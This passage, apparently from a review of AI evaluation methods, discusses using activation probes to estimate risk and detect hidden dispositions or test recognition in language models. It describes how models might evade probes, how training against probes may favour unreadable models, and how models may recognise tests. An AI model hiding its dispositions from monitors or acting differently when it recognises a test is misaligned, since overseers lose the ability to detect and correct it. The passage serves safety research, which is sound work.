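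A *probe* is a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Srivastava calculates a number of samples that is enough to estimate risk in real use with the help of a probe:

(18 / (γ²e²)) × ln(12/η).

Here *e* is the acceptable error, η is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and γ is the quality of the probe, where 1 is perfect. If *e* is 5 percentage points, η is 5% and γ is 0.9, about 49,000 samples are enough. If γ is 0.2, the number rises to nearly a million. Researchers need a reliable value of γ for this calculation, so they also have to know whether a probe that works in the laboratory will work elsewhere.

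Baum and colleagues raise a similar concern. If researchers check a probe only against behaviour someone has noticed, they don't know whether it works for behaviour nobody has noticed. They could instead test the probe on models built to have hidden dispositions, but planted dispositions may be easier to detect than ones that arise in ordinary training. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects something, training may favour models that the probe can't read. Zare adds that a feature that seems to represent honesty may not control what the model does.

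More modestly, researchers could use probes to check whether a model recognises a particular test. They could also try to suppress the internal activity associated with recognition, much as Pfungst used blinders. But the model might still recognise the test in some other way, just as a horse can see past blinders that are too small, so researchers should follow Pfungst and report uncertain cases separately instead of counting them as tests that the model didn't recognise.
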